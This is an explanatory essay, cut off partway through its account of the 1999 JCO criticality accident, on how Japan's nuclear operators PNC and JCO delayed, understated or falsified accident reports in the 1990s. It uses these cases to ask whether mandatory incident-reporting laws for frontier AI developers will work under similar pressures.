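# Japan's Nuclear Cover-ups and Mandatory Incident Reporting by AI Developers

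## What must an operator report, and how can pressure defeat the duty?

Regulators of dangerous technology learn about most accidents from the people who run it. Inspectors visit a nuclear plant now and then, while the staff are there day and night, so governments require the operator, the organisation that runs the plant, to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. A system that relies mainly on this reporting is called a self-reporting regime.

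Japan had a regime of this kind for its nuclear plants in the 1990s, and it failed three times in four years. In December 1995 sodium leaked and caught fire at Monju, a prototype reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. In March 1997 a fire and then an explosion wrecked a waste plant at Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo. The state-owned Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC, or Donen in Japanese) ran both plants and misreported both accidents. In September 1999 workers at another Tokaimura plant, owned by the private company JCO, accidentally set off a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. JCO had hidden some of its working methods from the regulator for years.

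Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have since placed a comparable duty on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These laws reopen a question that the Japanese cases raised: will an operator obey a legal duty to report its own accidents when a report could end its project?

The accidents at Monju, JCO and the waste plant that burned in 1997 all fell within Japan's national programme to make its own nuclear fuel. A fast breeder reactor such as Monju runs on plutonium and keeps the neutrons from each fission moving fast, so it can make more plutonium than it burns. Water would slow the neutrons down, so Monju's designers cooled it with liquid sodium, a metal that burns in air. The plutonium comes from reprocessing, which the English text of Japan's reactor law, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material,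 Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), defines as treating spent fuel chemically to separate out the usable material. The waste plant handled liquid waste from PNC's reprocessing plant next door. JCO's workers were preparing fuel for Joyo, an experimental fast breeder, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*.

### Four steps from accident to report

The authority gets a truthful report only if the operator's staff notice the event, recognise it as reportable, report it in time and describe it truthfully. For convenience, this section calls a failure at any of these steps concealment, although the word sounds like an accusation and some of these failures begin as confusion.

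| Step | What goes wrong | Form of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | Nobody looks, or nobody passes on what they saw | Omission: the authority hears nothing |
| Recognise it as reportable | The operator rates the event as too minor to report, or as something lesser than it was | Omission or understatement |
| Report in time | The notice comes hours, days or years late | Delay |
| Report truthfully | The operator leaves out the worst of it, or states what it knows to be untrue | Understatement or falsification |

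Omissions are the hardest to catch because the authority has no document to check. In June 2007 staff of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), which had absorbed PNC's successor, found nuclear contamination in a pipe duct at Tokaimura, outside the zone set aside for radioactive work, and attributed it to an old leak. JAEA's *報告漏れ等に関する調査結果の報告について* (2007), a letter to the supervising ministry about missing reports, adds that earlier accidents or faults around the same building had also gone unreported. The ministry then ordered the agency to search the history of every site where it used nuclear fuel material. Other omissions have come out through a single informant. CNIC's *NEWS WATCH from NUKE INFO TOKYO 65* (1998), the bulletin of a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, reports that on 7 April 1998 the government received an anonymous letter about 24 irradiated metal fragments that had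 left a Tokyo Electric Power reactor in 1995, and about a loss that the industry had covered up.

The second step depends on the reporting threshold, the degree of harm or danger above which an operator must report an event. No wording settles every case. When Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), reviewed its rules, it asked fuel plants whether they had met events that were hard to classify (*原子炉等規制法に基づく法令報告の改善に係る検討*, 2022). An NRA list of questions and answers about the rules covers one such case, small holes in a cooling system. The answer there is that no general exemption was possible and that operators should call the accident office whenever an event might be reportable. This advice is sensible, but operators must still decide which events might be reportable.

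PNC's conduct in its two accidents included most of the failures in the table. A newsletter commentary from the 原子力問題情報センター, a Japanese information centre on nuclear issues, listed late notice to the authorities, hidden photographs and video, and a fudged count of the checks on whether the 1997 fire was out. The last of these shows how an error can become a falsification. According to PNC's own account, *アスファルト固化処理施設の火災爆発事故の状況及び法令報告の記述の誤りについて* (1997), a section chief mistook a note on a whiteboard for an established fact and included it in a fax to outside bodies. Colleagues later learned that nobody had made the check at that time, but they left the statement alone because it was already public, and then had someone ask a plant worker to vouch for it. The false statement went into the report that PNC was legally required to submit.

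### Japan's reporting rules in 1995

The duty to report accidents rested on the 1957 reactor regulation law, which covers everything from refining uranium to disposing of waste. Article 62-3 of the current law covers accident reports. According to the NRA's review, operators give a first notice "immediately", then report the cause and countermeasures "without delay". These details come from the law as it stands after legislators amended it following the 1999 accident and again in 2002, after Tokyo Electric Power had falsified safety records. Operators already had to report accidents in the 1990s, and PNC filed its statutory report on the 1997 fire ten days after the event.

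Lying in such a report was a crime, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International noted when prosecutors indicted PNC and two of its officials in December 1997. It added that each man risked a fine of at most 200,000 yen, then about $1,600. Under the present law, even a small fine can have larger consequences. The law's chapter on refining lists thirteen grounds on which the authority may suspend or withdraw an operator's permit. Failure to report an accident is not among them, but an operator fined for breaking the Act becomes ineligible for a permit for two years, and ineligibility is a ground for withdrawal. An operator that files a false report could therefore, in principle, lose its permit if it is prosecuted and convicted.

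The penalties have also had gaps. In May 2026 the NRA decided to consider criminal penalties for false statements in applications for reactor safety screening, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). In 2025 an outside tip-off had alerted the NRA to falsified earthquake data at Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant.

Which agency received a report depended on the type of plant. *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to the International Atomic Energy Agency's study of the 2011 Fukushima accident, traces this division to 1978, when parliament reformed the system after a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship Mutsu shook public confidence. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) took over the licensing of commercial power reactors. Reactors still in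 development and the fuel cycle stayed formally under the prime minister and in practice under the Science and Technology Agency (STA). Monju was a reactor in development, and the two Tokaimura plants belonged to the fuel cycle, so the STA supervised all three.

The STA also had a stake in their success. It promoted PNC's work and provided the secretariat for the Atomic Energy Commission, which directed national policy on developing nuclear power. The 1978 reform had created a separate five-member Nuclear Safety Commission, which ministers had to consult before granting a permit. But that commission could only advise, and it relied on the STA for support. The government did not move it out of the STA until April 2000, when it had a staff of 20.

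Prefectures and towns had a second channel for learning about incidents. Under national law, the state alone is responsible for nuclear safety, but local governments wanted to know what was happening at the plants on their coast. *福井県の原子力行政* (2025), Fukui Prefecture's account of its nuclear administration, describes how accidents and faults followed the start-up of the prefecture's first commercial reactor in 1970, and how the prefecture and host towns had signed a safety agreement with the operators by January 1972. These agreements set a lower threshold for reporting than the law does, and the prefecture publishes minor faults that the national rules don't cover.

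Fukui and the city of Tsuruga signed their safety agreement for Monju on 29 May 1992, and the neighbouring municipalities made their own with PNC in December 1993. Fukui Prefecture's *高速増殖原型炉もんじゅ周辺環境の安全確保等に関する協定書*, the Monju agreement as revised in 2005 and 2017, lists in Article 7 thirteen kinds of event that the operator must report at once. They include any leak from equipment that holds sodium and any fire on the site. Staff who see sodium on the floor therefore have no threshold to interpret, which nearly removes the second step. Other articles let the prefecture and the city enter the plant and ask for limits on its use, but none sets a penalty for late or false notice.

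Local governments had their own instruments. Fukui had monitored radiation around the clock since 1976, and in 1981 its system detected a radioactive leak from the Tsuruga plant at an early stage. Such independent detection, the discovery of an event by someone other than the operator, is the main check on an operator that keeps quiet. But it works only for what the instruments measure. The sodium that leaked at Monju came from a secondary circuit and was not radioactive, so radiation monitors could not detect it and the prefecture depended on what PNC told it.

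### Three ways pressure can defeat the duty

Pressure defeats the duty most plainly when it leads the operator to break it. PNC had no shareholders or profits to defend, but it had a politically fragile programme. The newsletter commentary contrasts, with some exasperation, fast reactors abroad, which leaked sodium once or twice a year, with Japan, where a single leak led to calls for a review of the whole breeder policy. Public promises of safety made candour harder still. The essay *Japan's Disastrous "Safety Myth"*, on Nippon.com, describes a belief in absolute safety, tied above all to the nuclear industry, that denied the existence of risk. Once the public has been told that accidents cannot happen, honestly reporting the first one also means admitting that those assurances were wrong. In June 1997 the industry's own association, the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, called in a single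 sentence of *動燃の改革と今後の原子力研究開発のあり方* for severe measures over PNC's scandals and for care that the reform did not harm the fuel cycle policy.

The same commentary argued that concealment was irrational as well as wrong, because it did not reduce the punishment and its exposure did far more harm to the operator than the accident would have. That was clearly true for PNC. The argument is weaker as a general rule, because concealment that is never exposed does the operator no harm, and no commentary includes those cases.

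Pressure can also lead the authority to leave the duty unenforced. An agency that wants a project to succeed has reasons not to look hard, and one that rarely inspects cannot tell whether an operator has had no incidents or has failed to report them. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body with no interest in exaggerating the point, writes that the regulator visited the JCO plant only twice a year and never while it was running. The IAEA annex lists the STA's ineffective inspection among the contributing causes of the 1999 accident. Infrequent inspection may result from a small budget as easily as from divided loyalty, and the number of visits alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The STA was able to act when it chose to. It shut PNC's Tokai facility from December 1997 to June 1998, according to CNIC's *NEWS WATCH from NUKE INFO TOKYO 66* (1998), which was a far heavier sanction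 than any fine in the statute. The stated reason was careless handling of radioactive waste.

Finally, pressure can defeat the duty without anyone breaking a rule. Industry gets the duty narrowed before it becomes law, through a higher threshold, a shorter list of reportable events or a longer deadline, and operators then comply fully with a duty that no longer covers the awkward cases. The same bargaining happens whenever the authority revises existing rules. The NRA's list of questions includes proposals to exempt equipment that fails in the safe direction, control rods that go in too far, and damage found during an inspection while the part is not in use. In November 2023 the NRA itself proposed that fuel plants should no longer have to report a fault merely because it had "hindered the business" (NRA, *核燃料施設等における原子炉等規制法に基づく法令報告の改善に係る関係規則改正案等及び意見公募の実施並びに今後の対応方針*, 2023).

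Some cuts of this kind are reasonable. A lost production day is weak evidence about safety, and an authority that receives too many trivial reports may miss a serious one. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are harder to judge. A control rod that goes in too far harms nobody, but its operators did not intend the movement, and the next fault may move a rod out instead. Whether such an event should be reported depends on what the reports are for, which is the first question on the NRA's list. The threshold can be high if reports exist to raise the alarm, but it must be low if they exist to help other plants learn. An operator under pressure will usually prefer to treat them as alarms.

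Narrowing the duty is also the hardest of these defeats to detect. If an operator breaks the law, a letter or an inspector may eventually reveal it. If an authority fails to enforce the law, there is still a recorded violation with no sanction. But if the duty never covered the event, there is no violation to find, and the evidence is the difference between the rule legislators first proposed and the one they passed.

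## What was hidden after the Monju sodium leak?

The sodium fire at Monju was too large for PNC to argue that it fell below the reporting threshold. The leak injured no one and did not damage the reactor itself, but PNC disclosed less than it knew for the next five weeks.

### The accident by the clock

Monju had restarted on 6 December 1995 after a planned shutdown, and on the evening of 8 December its operators were raising the power for a test at 40% of electrical output. *Sodium Leak at Monju (I)*, by the PNC engineers Mikami, Shono and Hiroi, sets out the sequence, and a summary that PNC wrote for the Atomic Energy Commission adds detail from the control room. At 19:47 an alarm warned of hot sodium in one of the three secondary loops, which carry heat from the reactor's own sodium circuit to the steam generators. Smoke detectors sounded at about the same moment, and the leak detector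 a minute later. Staff opened the door of the pipe room, saw smoke and concluded that sodium was leaking. But the gauge that should have shown the size of the leak showed no obvious change, so they took the leak to be small and at 20:00 began an ordinary, gradual reduction in power.

At about 20:50 the crew noticed that fire detectors had gone off in many more rooms. They opened the door again and saw thicker white smoke. They shut the reactor down by hand at 21:20, 93 minutes after the first alarm. The ventilation kept running until an automatic interlock shut it off at 23:13. For almost three and a half hours, it had fed air to the fire and carried fumes through the building and outdoors. The crew finished draining the loop at 00:15.

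The flowing sodium had shaken a thermometer's sheath until it snapped, and sodium leaked through the broken fitting. Early estimates of the leak were far too high. WISE (1995), an anti-nuclear newsletter from Amsterdam, reported three tonnes, or up to five according to the broadcaster NHK. PNC's final figure, which Fukui Prefecture also uses, is about 640 kg. Workers recovered some 410 kg indoors, and the other 230 kg went into the open air.

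That was still more than four times the 150 kg that PNC's safety analysis had allowed for in the pipe room, according to *高速増殖炉「もんじゅ」の来歴（4）* (2020), a history of the reactor by the law professor 安念. Green Left's *Fast breeder accident covered up* (1996) carried an account from CNIC, which said instead that the licensing review had accepted a leak of 150 cubic metres. The two figures cannot describe the same scenario, and 安念's is probably more reliable because the history goes through the safety review in detail.

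The fire made holes in a ventilation duct and a steel walkway, left a mound of residue three metres across, and thinned the steel floor plate by up to 1.5 mm. The accident rated level 1 out of 7 on the international scale of nuclear events. 安念 judges that it was not especially serious from an engineering standpoint. Jinzaburo Takagi of CNIC thought at the time that luck had prevented a disaster, because the reactor was at only 40% power and the leak was far from the core.

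Whether the operators broke their own rules is less clear than the early coverage suggested. WISE's *The Monju accident fall-out* (1996) called the slow shutdown a violation of the manual, and CNIC said the same about leaving the fans on. But Mikami and colleagues describe a normal shutdown as the correct procedure for what the operators took to be a small leak, and according to PNC's summary, the written procedure had them stop the fans only after draining had begun. PNC conceded in both accounts that the procedures were bad. Fukui Prefecture's interim report of 26 December supports this. According to WISE, it found that the manual gave the duty manager no authority to stop the reactor, that the gauges for the size of a leak were in a different room from the alarms, and that no cameras watched the sodium pipes. If that is right, PNC had rather little misconduct in the control room to hide,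 but it did have a frightening-looking room where the sodium had leaked.

### The late call and the films

PNC was slow to call the local authorities. According to WISE, Governor Yukio Kurita complained that PNC had waited nearly an hour after the shutdown before contacting the prefecture. *Fire by Sodium Coolant Leak at Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, Monju*, Iino's teaching case for engineering students, also gives a delay of about an hour, but not when it began. If the delay began at the first alarm, the prefecture heard at about 20:45, while the fire was still growing. If it began at the shutdown, the prefecture heard after 22:00, some two and a half hours into the leak. Mikami and colleagues admit a delay without giving a time. Iino blames weak oversight and bureaucracy inside PNC, and there is no sign that anyone deliberately delayed the call.

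At about 2 a.m. on 9 December, less than two hours after the crew had drained the loop, PNC staff took a video camera into the pipe room and shot what became known as the "2 o'clock video". *Japan*, a Global Voices article about the film's release on YouTube in early 2008, describes men in silver suits, sodium compounds hanging from the air ducts and a small mountain of residue. The article also translates a blogger's report from a later lawsuit against PNC, in which the plaintiffs said that a copy reached PNC's Tokyo headquarters at 21:30 on 9 December and that employees there watched it. PNC's successor, JAEA, accepted that a copy had been at headquarters, but none of the accounts names the viewers or gives their rank, so it remains unclear how far up PNC the knowledge went that evening.

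PNC had described the accident as a minor leak that "caused some fumes", and it gave broadcasters about a minute of tape showing intact pipes, clean floors and one lump of residue in a corner. Accounts of the tapes differ in detail. WISE lists two releases, of one and four minutes, and says PNC claimed to have no other footage although recordings of eleven and four minutes existed. CNIC describes a single release, cut from originals of four and ten minutes. Both say PNC edited out the damage, and 安念 adds that it passed off a cut version as the "master". Five years later, The Japan Times reported from Tsuruga that PNC had also ordered its staff to keep quiet about the real tapes.

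PNC understated the damage for three days. Prefectural officials exposed it by entering the pipe room on 11 December and filming inside, since the prefecture's radiation monitors could not reveal the damage. STA officials went in separately later with PNC staff. The prefecture's pictures showed a room that WISE compared to a heap of rubble. The day after they came out, the governor protested to the prime minister, Tomiichi Murayama, and demanded a halt to all test plans at Monju.

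The longer recordings took more time to emerge. On 20 December the deputy head of the plant admitted at a press conference that the released tape was a cut version and that the original had seemed too shocking to show. The accounts do not explain what prompted the admission, though the prefecture's pictures had already made the short tape impossible to defend. On 22 December STA investigators found a third PNC recording. WISE reported that it showed workers in the room at 6 a.m. on 9 December, four hours earlier than PNC had stated. This was very likely the 2 o'clock video, and "6 a.m." may be a garbling of "six hours after the leak". Either way, PNC had given a false time for its first entry. On 25 December PNC's own inquiry confirmed that a copy had gone to headquarters, but PNC did not make this public until 12 January 1996. None of these accounts mentions a whistleblower.

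PNC itself admitted less than this. Mikami and colleagues acknowledge "concealment of some of the videotape records". PNC's summary concedes that outside bodies did not get a correct picture of the site and the public did not get a prompt one. The Japan Times' *High court nullifies approval of Monju reactor program* (2003) goes further and states that PNC submitted a falsified report, but does not identify which one. The false time of entry is the clearest candidate for what was falsified.

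| What PNC did | Form of concealment | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Called the prefecture about an hour late | Delay | The prefecture could see it for itself |
| Called the leak minor | Understatement | Prefectural officials' film, 11 December |
| Released a cut tape and said there was no more footage | Understatement in the cutting, falsification in the claim | Deputy plant head's admission, 20 December |
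| Kept the 2 a.m. film from the press and the STA | Omission | STA investigators, 22 December |
| Gave a false time for its first entry | Falsification | The third recording, 22 December |
| Did not disclose the copy at headquarters | Omission | PNC's own inquiry, 25 December |

The claim that the leak was minor may have been honest at first, since the operators believed it at 8 p.m., but nobody who had seen the film could still have believed it after 2 a.m.

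Mikami and colleagues argue that the leak, a problem of technical trust, and the hidden tapes, a problem of social trust, "must be considered separately", but the two overlap. The 2 a.m. film was the earliest record of what burning sodium had done to the room, and workers began clearing residue from the floor on 14 December, eight days before the STA found the third tape. Investigators had been into the room by then, so probably little evidence was lost. But PNC had withheld technical evidence from the agency examining the accident, as well as embarrassing footage from the public.

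### Shigeo Nishimura's inquiry and the lawsuit

On 21 December PNC assigned Shigeo Nishimura to its internal inquiry. Nishimura was 49, had joined the corporation in 1969 and had become deputy head of its general affairs department that October. He had to find out why the plant had been slow to notify the authorities and why staff had edited and hidden the film. 安念 infers that this put him in the painful position of investigating his own superiors. He worked on the inquiry for 16 days, according to JAEA's closing brief of February 2007, and stayed at work overnight on four of them.

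PNC held three press conferences on the findings on 12 January 1996. Nishimura attended the third, which was meant to deal with questions left over from the first. He opened it by saying that the inquiry had established on 10 January that the headquarters copy existed. The inquiry had actually established this on 25 December, so PNC had withheld the discovery for eighteen days, rather than the two his date implied. The conference ended at 22:05, and Nishimura took his own life early the next morning.

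His widow, Toshiko, and their two sons sued in October 2004 for about 148 million yen. They argued that PNC had forced him to give the false date to keep responsibility from reaching its most senior managers. JAEA, as defendant, replied that PNC's president had told everyone at the preparatory meeting, including Nishimura, to give the true date. The family pointed to one of four draft answers, on which somebody had faintly written "about 1/10" and "12/25". JAEA answered that nobody knew why and that this draft had not been circulated at the meeting. It did not dispute that the directors sitting with Nishimura had left his statement uncorrected. It argued that a correction from people outside the inquiry team would have caused confusion at the conference, and that the directors had intended to correct the date the next morning. On appeal, the family cited testimony from a member of PNC's press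 office to deny that PNC had planned any correction. JAEA replied in its appeal brief that the witness had said only that no order to prepare one had come from above.

The courts rejected the claim at every level. The Tokyo District Court ruled on 14 May 2007 that there was no objective evidence that PNC had forced Nishimura to lie (The Japan Times, *Court rejects lawsuit over Monju coverup suicide*, 2007). The High Court ruled on 29 October 2009, according to JAEA's chronology of the case. In January 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the finding that PNC could not have predicted the death (The Japan Times, *Top court nixes Monju suicide suit*, 2012).

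These rulings concerned an employer's duty of care to one employee. They did not clear PNC of hiding the videos, which it had admitted, and they do not explain why a man who had led the inquiry himself gave the wrong date. Retellings in which PNC made him lie, including the captions on the released film, go beyond what the family could prove. JAEA itself called the reason for his death unknown, so a confident statement about it would also go too far. Whoever first thought of giving the wrong date, it was still a falsification, made in PNC's name and left uncorrected that night by directors who were in the room.

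### The shutdown until 2010

PNC seems to have faced little formal punishment for any of this. Neither Fukui Prefecture's account of the accident nor 安念's history records a fine or a prosecution over Monju, whereas the false report on the 1997 Tokaimura fire led to an indictment. The STA's response was mainly technical. On 9 February 1996 it published a report listing 14 problem areas, and PNC replied within three weeks. The STA then published an interim report in May and its final findings in February 1997.

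PNC changed its notification procedure so that the person in charge on site had to make the first report immediately, and on 1 April 1996 it opened a public information section at headquarters. By October 2002 its successor, the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute, could tell Fukui that an officer was on duty at Monju around the clock to make the first call. These were sensible responses to a late telephone call, but they would not have stopped a manager from hiding a tape.

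The more serious consequence was the delay. The leak had interrupted the official inspection that Monju had to pass before full operation, and the reactor did not run again until 6 May 2010, almost fourteen and a half years later. 安念 names PNC's habit of concealment as the largest cause of the delay. There is good support for this, since a restart needed the governor's approval, and the governor had learned the state of the plant from his own officials after PNC had shown the public something else. Ryutaro Hashimoto, who became prime minister in January 1996, publicly expressed disgust at PNC. Five years on, The Japan Times found many residents still unconvinced that the plant was safe. An anti-nuclear activist there also alleged that members of the prefectural assembly wanted to trade a restart for a bullet-train line, so the restart may have depended on more than trust.

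PNC would have lost years even if it had released every tape on the first morning. In June 1996 it tried to reproduce the fire by leaking 690 kg of sodium into a concrete test chamber, and the sodium corroded five holes through a steel floor plate like those protecting Monju's concrete. Concrete contains water, which reacts violently with sodium. The test result was new to everyone involved. PNC argued that the heat in the small chamber had driven moisture out of its walls, causing a faster kind of corrosion than in the accident. The STA largely accepted this, but the Nuclear Safety Commission wanted more evidence. In June 2001 the operator applied to modify the plant so that it could drain leaking sodium faster, and it received the permit in December 2002.

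The courts then caused another delay. Residents had been challenging the 1983 permit to build Monju since 1985, ten years before the leak. In January 2003 the Kanazawa branch of the Nagoya High Court declared the permit void, and the Supreme Court did not reverse that judgment until 30 May 2005, as The Japan Times' *Top court rules in favor of Monju* reported. The accident had become one of the central issues in the case because it called the safety review into question, which it would have done even if no film had been hidden.

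In March 2008, a sodium leak detector on the primary circuit raised an alarm, and the operator was again slow to report it. According to Fukui Prefecture, the national regulator ordered improvements and special inspections, and the operator drew up a plan with 42 items. The regulator was not satisfied until February 2010. The new drains and the lawsuit were no longer obstacles by then, so this last part of the delay is the most clearly attributable to poor reporting. The causes of the delay in earlier years overlap too much to separate, and 安念's ranking of them is a judgement rather than a measurement.

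## What did the two Tokaimura accidents reveal about reporting?

PNC's next serious accident after the Monju leak was the March 1997 fire at its Tokaimura waste plant. In the fifteen months between them, PNC had rewritten its rules on notifying the authorities and opened a public information section, so the fire is a fair test of whether an operator reports truthfully once it has been caught. JCO reported its 1999 accident to the STA within 44 minutes. But for up to fourteen years it had kept its working methods from the STA, and a duty to report accidents did not cover them.

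### The fire and the check that nobody made

The waste plant mixed mildly radioactive liquid with hot asphalt and poured the mixture into steel drums to harden. The liquid contained sodium nitrate, which feeds combustion, so a drum that stayed too hot could keep heating itself. Iino's *Case 2*, a companion to the teaching case on Monju, describes engineers running a trial at a reduced flow rate although a thermometer at the outlet had not worked well for years. Filled drums caught fire at 10:06 on 11 March 1997. Subcontractors' operators sprayed water for one minute, just long enough to put out the flames, and told the engineers. According to Iino, no engineer responsible for the operation came to look during the next ten hours.

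At 20:04 the plant exploded, breaking windows, shutters and doors. Nobody was inside, but 42 people were working in neighbouring buildings, according to PNC's summary of 27 March 1997. Several dozen workers were due to go in forty minutes later, according to Iino. PNC tested 112 people, found traces of radioactivity in 37, and estimated the highest intake at less than 1/2,100 of the legal limit. The Laka Foundation's *Fire and Explosion at the Bituminization Demonstration Facility of the Reprocessing Plant* reproduces the official rating, which was level 3 on the international scale, two levels above Monju. One of those levels reflected PNC's failure to learn enough from an earlier accident of the same kind.

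PNC had evidently learned something from Monju. It released thirty minutes of unedited film that its staff had shot about three hours after the explosion, according to Nuclear Monitor's *Explosion at PNC Tokai reprocessing plant* (1997). But PNC was again late in making the first call. It told the STA about the fire at 10:40, and Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto complained that staff had inspected the site before calling.

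The report that PNC filed under the reactor law on 21 March stated that staff had looked from the operating area at about 10:22 and judged the fire to be out, but nobody had done so. The whiteboard note behind the statement recorded only a briefing, according to PNC's account of 15 April. At 10:22 a department head was telling colleagues at the site command post that a drum was smoking, that a water spray had put the fire out and that staff were checking whether it had been a fire. The fax that repeated the note at 10:38 left out that doubt. By then the time of the briefing had become the time the fire went out, and the 21 March report gave it as the time of a visual inspection.

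PNC had ten days between the fax and the statutory report to correct this. In its account, PNC concedes that the managers in charge thought the published statement too awkward to change and decided they needed something to back it up. They had subordinates ask an operator to say that somebody had rechecked the fire. The Japan Times' *Criminal charges sought against PNC officials* (1997) gives a harsher version from STA sources, who said PNC officers pressed contractors' workers to testify that they had watched the fire die. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan at a Boil Over Nuclear Agency's Coverups* reported that senior officials had also pressed colleagues not to correct the record in public. None of these accounts names who gave the order, and there is no evidence that PNC's Tokyo headquarters knew.

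PNC said it discovered the error on 8 April, four weeks after the fire, but did not explain how. The Christian Science Monitor credited official investigations with the discovery, which is plausible because people who had gone looking for a witness were unlikely to volunteer the truth.

PNC lied about having checked at 10:22 that the fire was out, but the fire may well have been out. *動燃アスファルト固化処理施設における火災爆発事故*, an account by 板垣, 小林 and 田村 in a Japanese database of engineering failures, accepts that the water put out the fire and blames the explosion on insufficient cooling afterwards. The lie about the check still mattered a great deal, because the explosion would have seemed like bad luck if someone had looked and found everything in order, whereas if nobody had looked, PNC had left a room full of hot drums unattended, relying on a message that even its senders were unsure about.

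### The prosecution of PNC

On 16 April the STA filed a criminal complaint with the police against PNC and three officials, its first under the reactor law. The Japan Times called it unusual for an agency to seek the prosecution of a public corporation it supervised. A week later police searched PNC's head office and the Tokaimura plant. This was the first police raid on nuclear facilities over a plant accident, according to The Japan Times' *Police raid PNC Tokai plant offices* (1997).

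On 4 December prosecutors indicted PNC and two officials, one fewer official than the STA had named. Nuclear Engineering International reported the charges before there was a verdict, but the two men faced little punishment, since the law capped the penalty at 200,000 yen each. Cheng (1997) reported in *Another nuclear accident in Japan* that PNC had already demoted a department head and four junior employees, and called the demotions symbolic.

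The charges are still notable because PNC had apparently escaped prosecution over Monju. The likeliest reason for the difference is that it was a crime to falsify an accident report to the government, but not to cut a videotape for broadcasters or tell a press conference the wrong date. An operator that wanted to avoid prosecution therefore had to be careful about that one report. PNC put its false statement in it, apparently without anyone having planned to deceive the STA when the story began.

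### Thirty hours at Fugen

PNC's next late report came at the height of the scandal over the fire. On 10 April it had set up a reform headquarters under its president, Toshiyuki Kondo, and made crisis management one of the headquarters' tasks. On 14 April tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, leaked from a pipe at Fugen, a PNC reactor in Tsuruga, and exposed at least 11 workers. Cheng reported that the government heard about the leak more than 30 hours later. PNC admitted the delay on 15 April. In a paper dated the same day, it explained its false report on the fire to a government panel on fast breeder reactors. Hashimoto said he was "disgusted".

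Cheng wrote that the STA ordered PNC to suspend all its operations within hours. The Christian Science Monitor listed four plants that were then shut: Monju, Fugen, the Tokaimura waste plant and a plutonium fuel plant where gauges had given faulty readings in March. The list probably shows more accurately what the order meant in practice.

Neither newspaper explained why the call took so long. PNC had little to gain from hiding a small leak, and staff may have been unsure whether they had to report it, or may have waited for permission from above. Four days was also too short for a reform headquarters to change habits at a reactor on the other side of the country. But PNC had adopted a rule after Monju that the person in charge on site must make the first call immediately, and that rule either did not apply at Fugen or did not work there. The delay of more than a day counts against the idea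 that exposure alone teaches an operator to report promptly, because PNC had, by its own account, discovered the false statement about the fire six days before the leak, and its president was personally leading the reform.

### What JCO was licensed to do

JCO was a wholly owned subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining. Most of its business was processing uranium for ordinary power stations in two large buildings. That uranium contained no more than 5% uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. The accident happened in a third, much smaller building, where JCO made fuel material containing almost 19% uranium-235 for PNC's experimental reactor Joyo. A specialist who had visited the building told Nuclear Engineering International that JCO ran it "like a back-street workshop".

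Uranium-235 releases neutrons when it splits, and a chain reaction sustains itself when enough of those neutrons hit other uranium-235 nuclei before they escape. A plant can prevent this by keeping the solution dilute, the quantity small or the vessel narrow, since neutrons escape easily from a thin column. Under JCO's approved process, according to the Mito District Court's judgment, published by Courts of Japan, workers were to dissolve uranium powder in a column no more than 17.5 cm across, purify the solution, hold it in a storage column and pass it to a precipitation tank, where ammonia would turn the uranium into a solid. They would then heat the solid to get a purer powder. If PNC wanted a liquid, they would dissolve the powder again and mix the solution to an even concentration.

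The precipitation tank was the weak point. It was 45 cm wide and had a water jacket that could reflect neutrons back in, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999). The only protection was a limit of 2.4 kg of uranium per batch, so the licence also allowed only one batch at a time in the line between the dissolving column and the tank. The tank was safe as long as JCO followed this rule, but JCO broke it as soon as production began.

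### Fourteen years of changes

The court reconstructed the changes from 1985 onwards.

| When | What JCO did | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1985 | Ran several batches through the line at once | Practice from the first production run under the licence |
| January 1993 | Dissolved powder in steel buckets instead of the column | Head of manufacturing |
| Early 1995 | Planned to mix the solution in the storage column, through temporary pipes | Two manufacturing managers |
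| 8 September 1995 | Approved all of these practices | Safety committee |
| November 1996, revised October 1997 | Wrote the buckets and the storage column into a manual | Head of manufacturing |
| 29 September 1999 | Mixed the solution in the precipitation tank | One planning officer, by telephone |

PNC's orders prompted two of these changes. In late 1992 PNC needed solution quickly, and JCO switched to buckets because cleaning and inspecting the dissolving column took too long. The deputy head of manufacturing personally taught the workers the method. In December 1993 PNC asked for twice the usual quantity in one shipment. Until then JCO had mixed the liquid by dividing each batch equally among ten containers. That was too slow for the new order, so its staff worked out how to circulate the solution through the storage column with a pump.

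JCO had ignored the one-batch rule since 1985, and its workers had started using buckets before its revenue fell by about 48% between 1993 and 1998. Accounts of the accident often begin with that commercial pressure, but cost-cutting had more to do with who was on shift in 1999. From 1996 JCO gave the small building to a "special crew" that also handled odd jobs such as waste water, and it had last taught the whole site about chain reactions in August 1992.

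JCO knowingly hid its use of buckets. Days after the accident, Hiroyuki Ogawa, the plant's head of manufacturing, disclosed the manual at a news conference and said, "We knew if we asked for formal approval, we would not get it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site*. Ogawa said his concern was the toxic fumes from dissolving uranium in open buckets. That fits the court's finding that the safety committee, meeting in 1995, saw no danger of a chain reaction in any of the new methods. JCO's managers seem to have hidden a practice they expected the regulator to reject, without believing that it could cause a nuclear accident.

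They had some excuse on that point, because the storage column was so narrow that even seven batches in it were unlikely to start a chain reaction. But the committee had agreed to drop the rule that protected the precipitation tank, and the people who later used the tank did not know why the rule existed.

### The accident and the first report

In September 1999 the special crew began JCO's first batch of solution in almost three years. The crew leader had never made the solution and had not read the manual. On 28 September the temporary pipes for the storage column were awkward to use, so a worker suggested using the precipitation tank, which had a stirrer and an opening that would fit a funnel. The leader believed that uranium could not go critical as a liquid.

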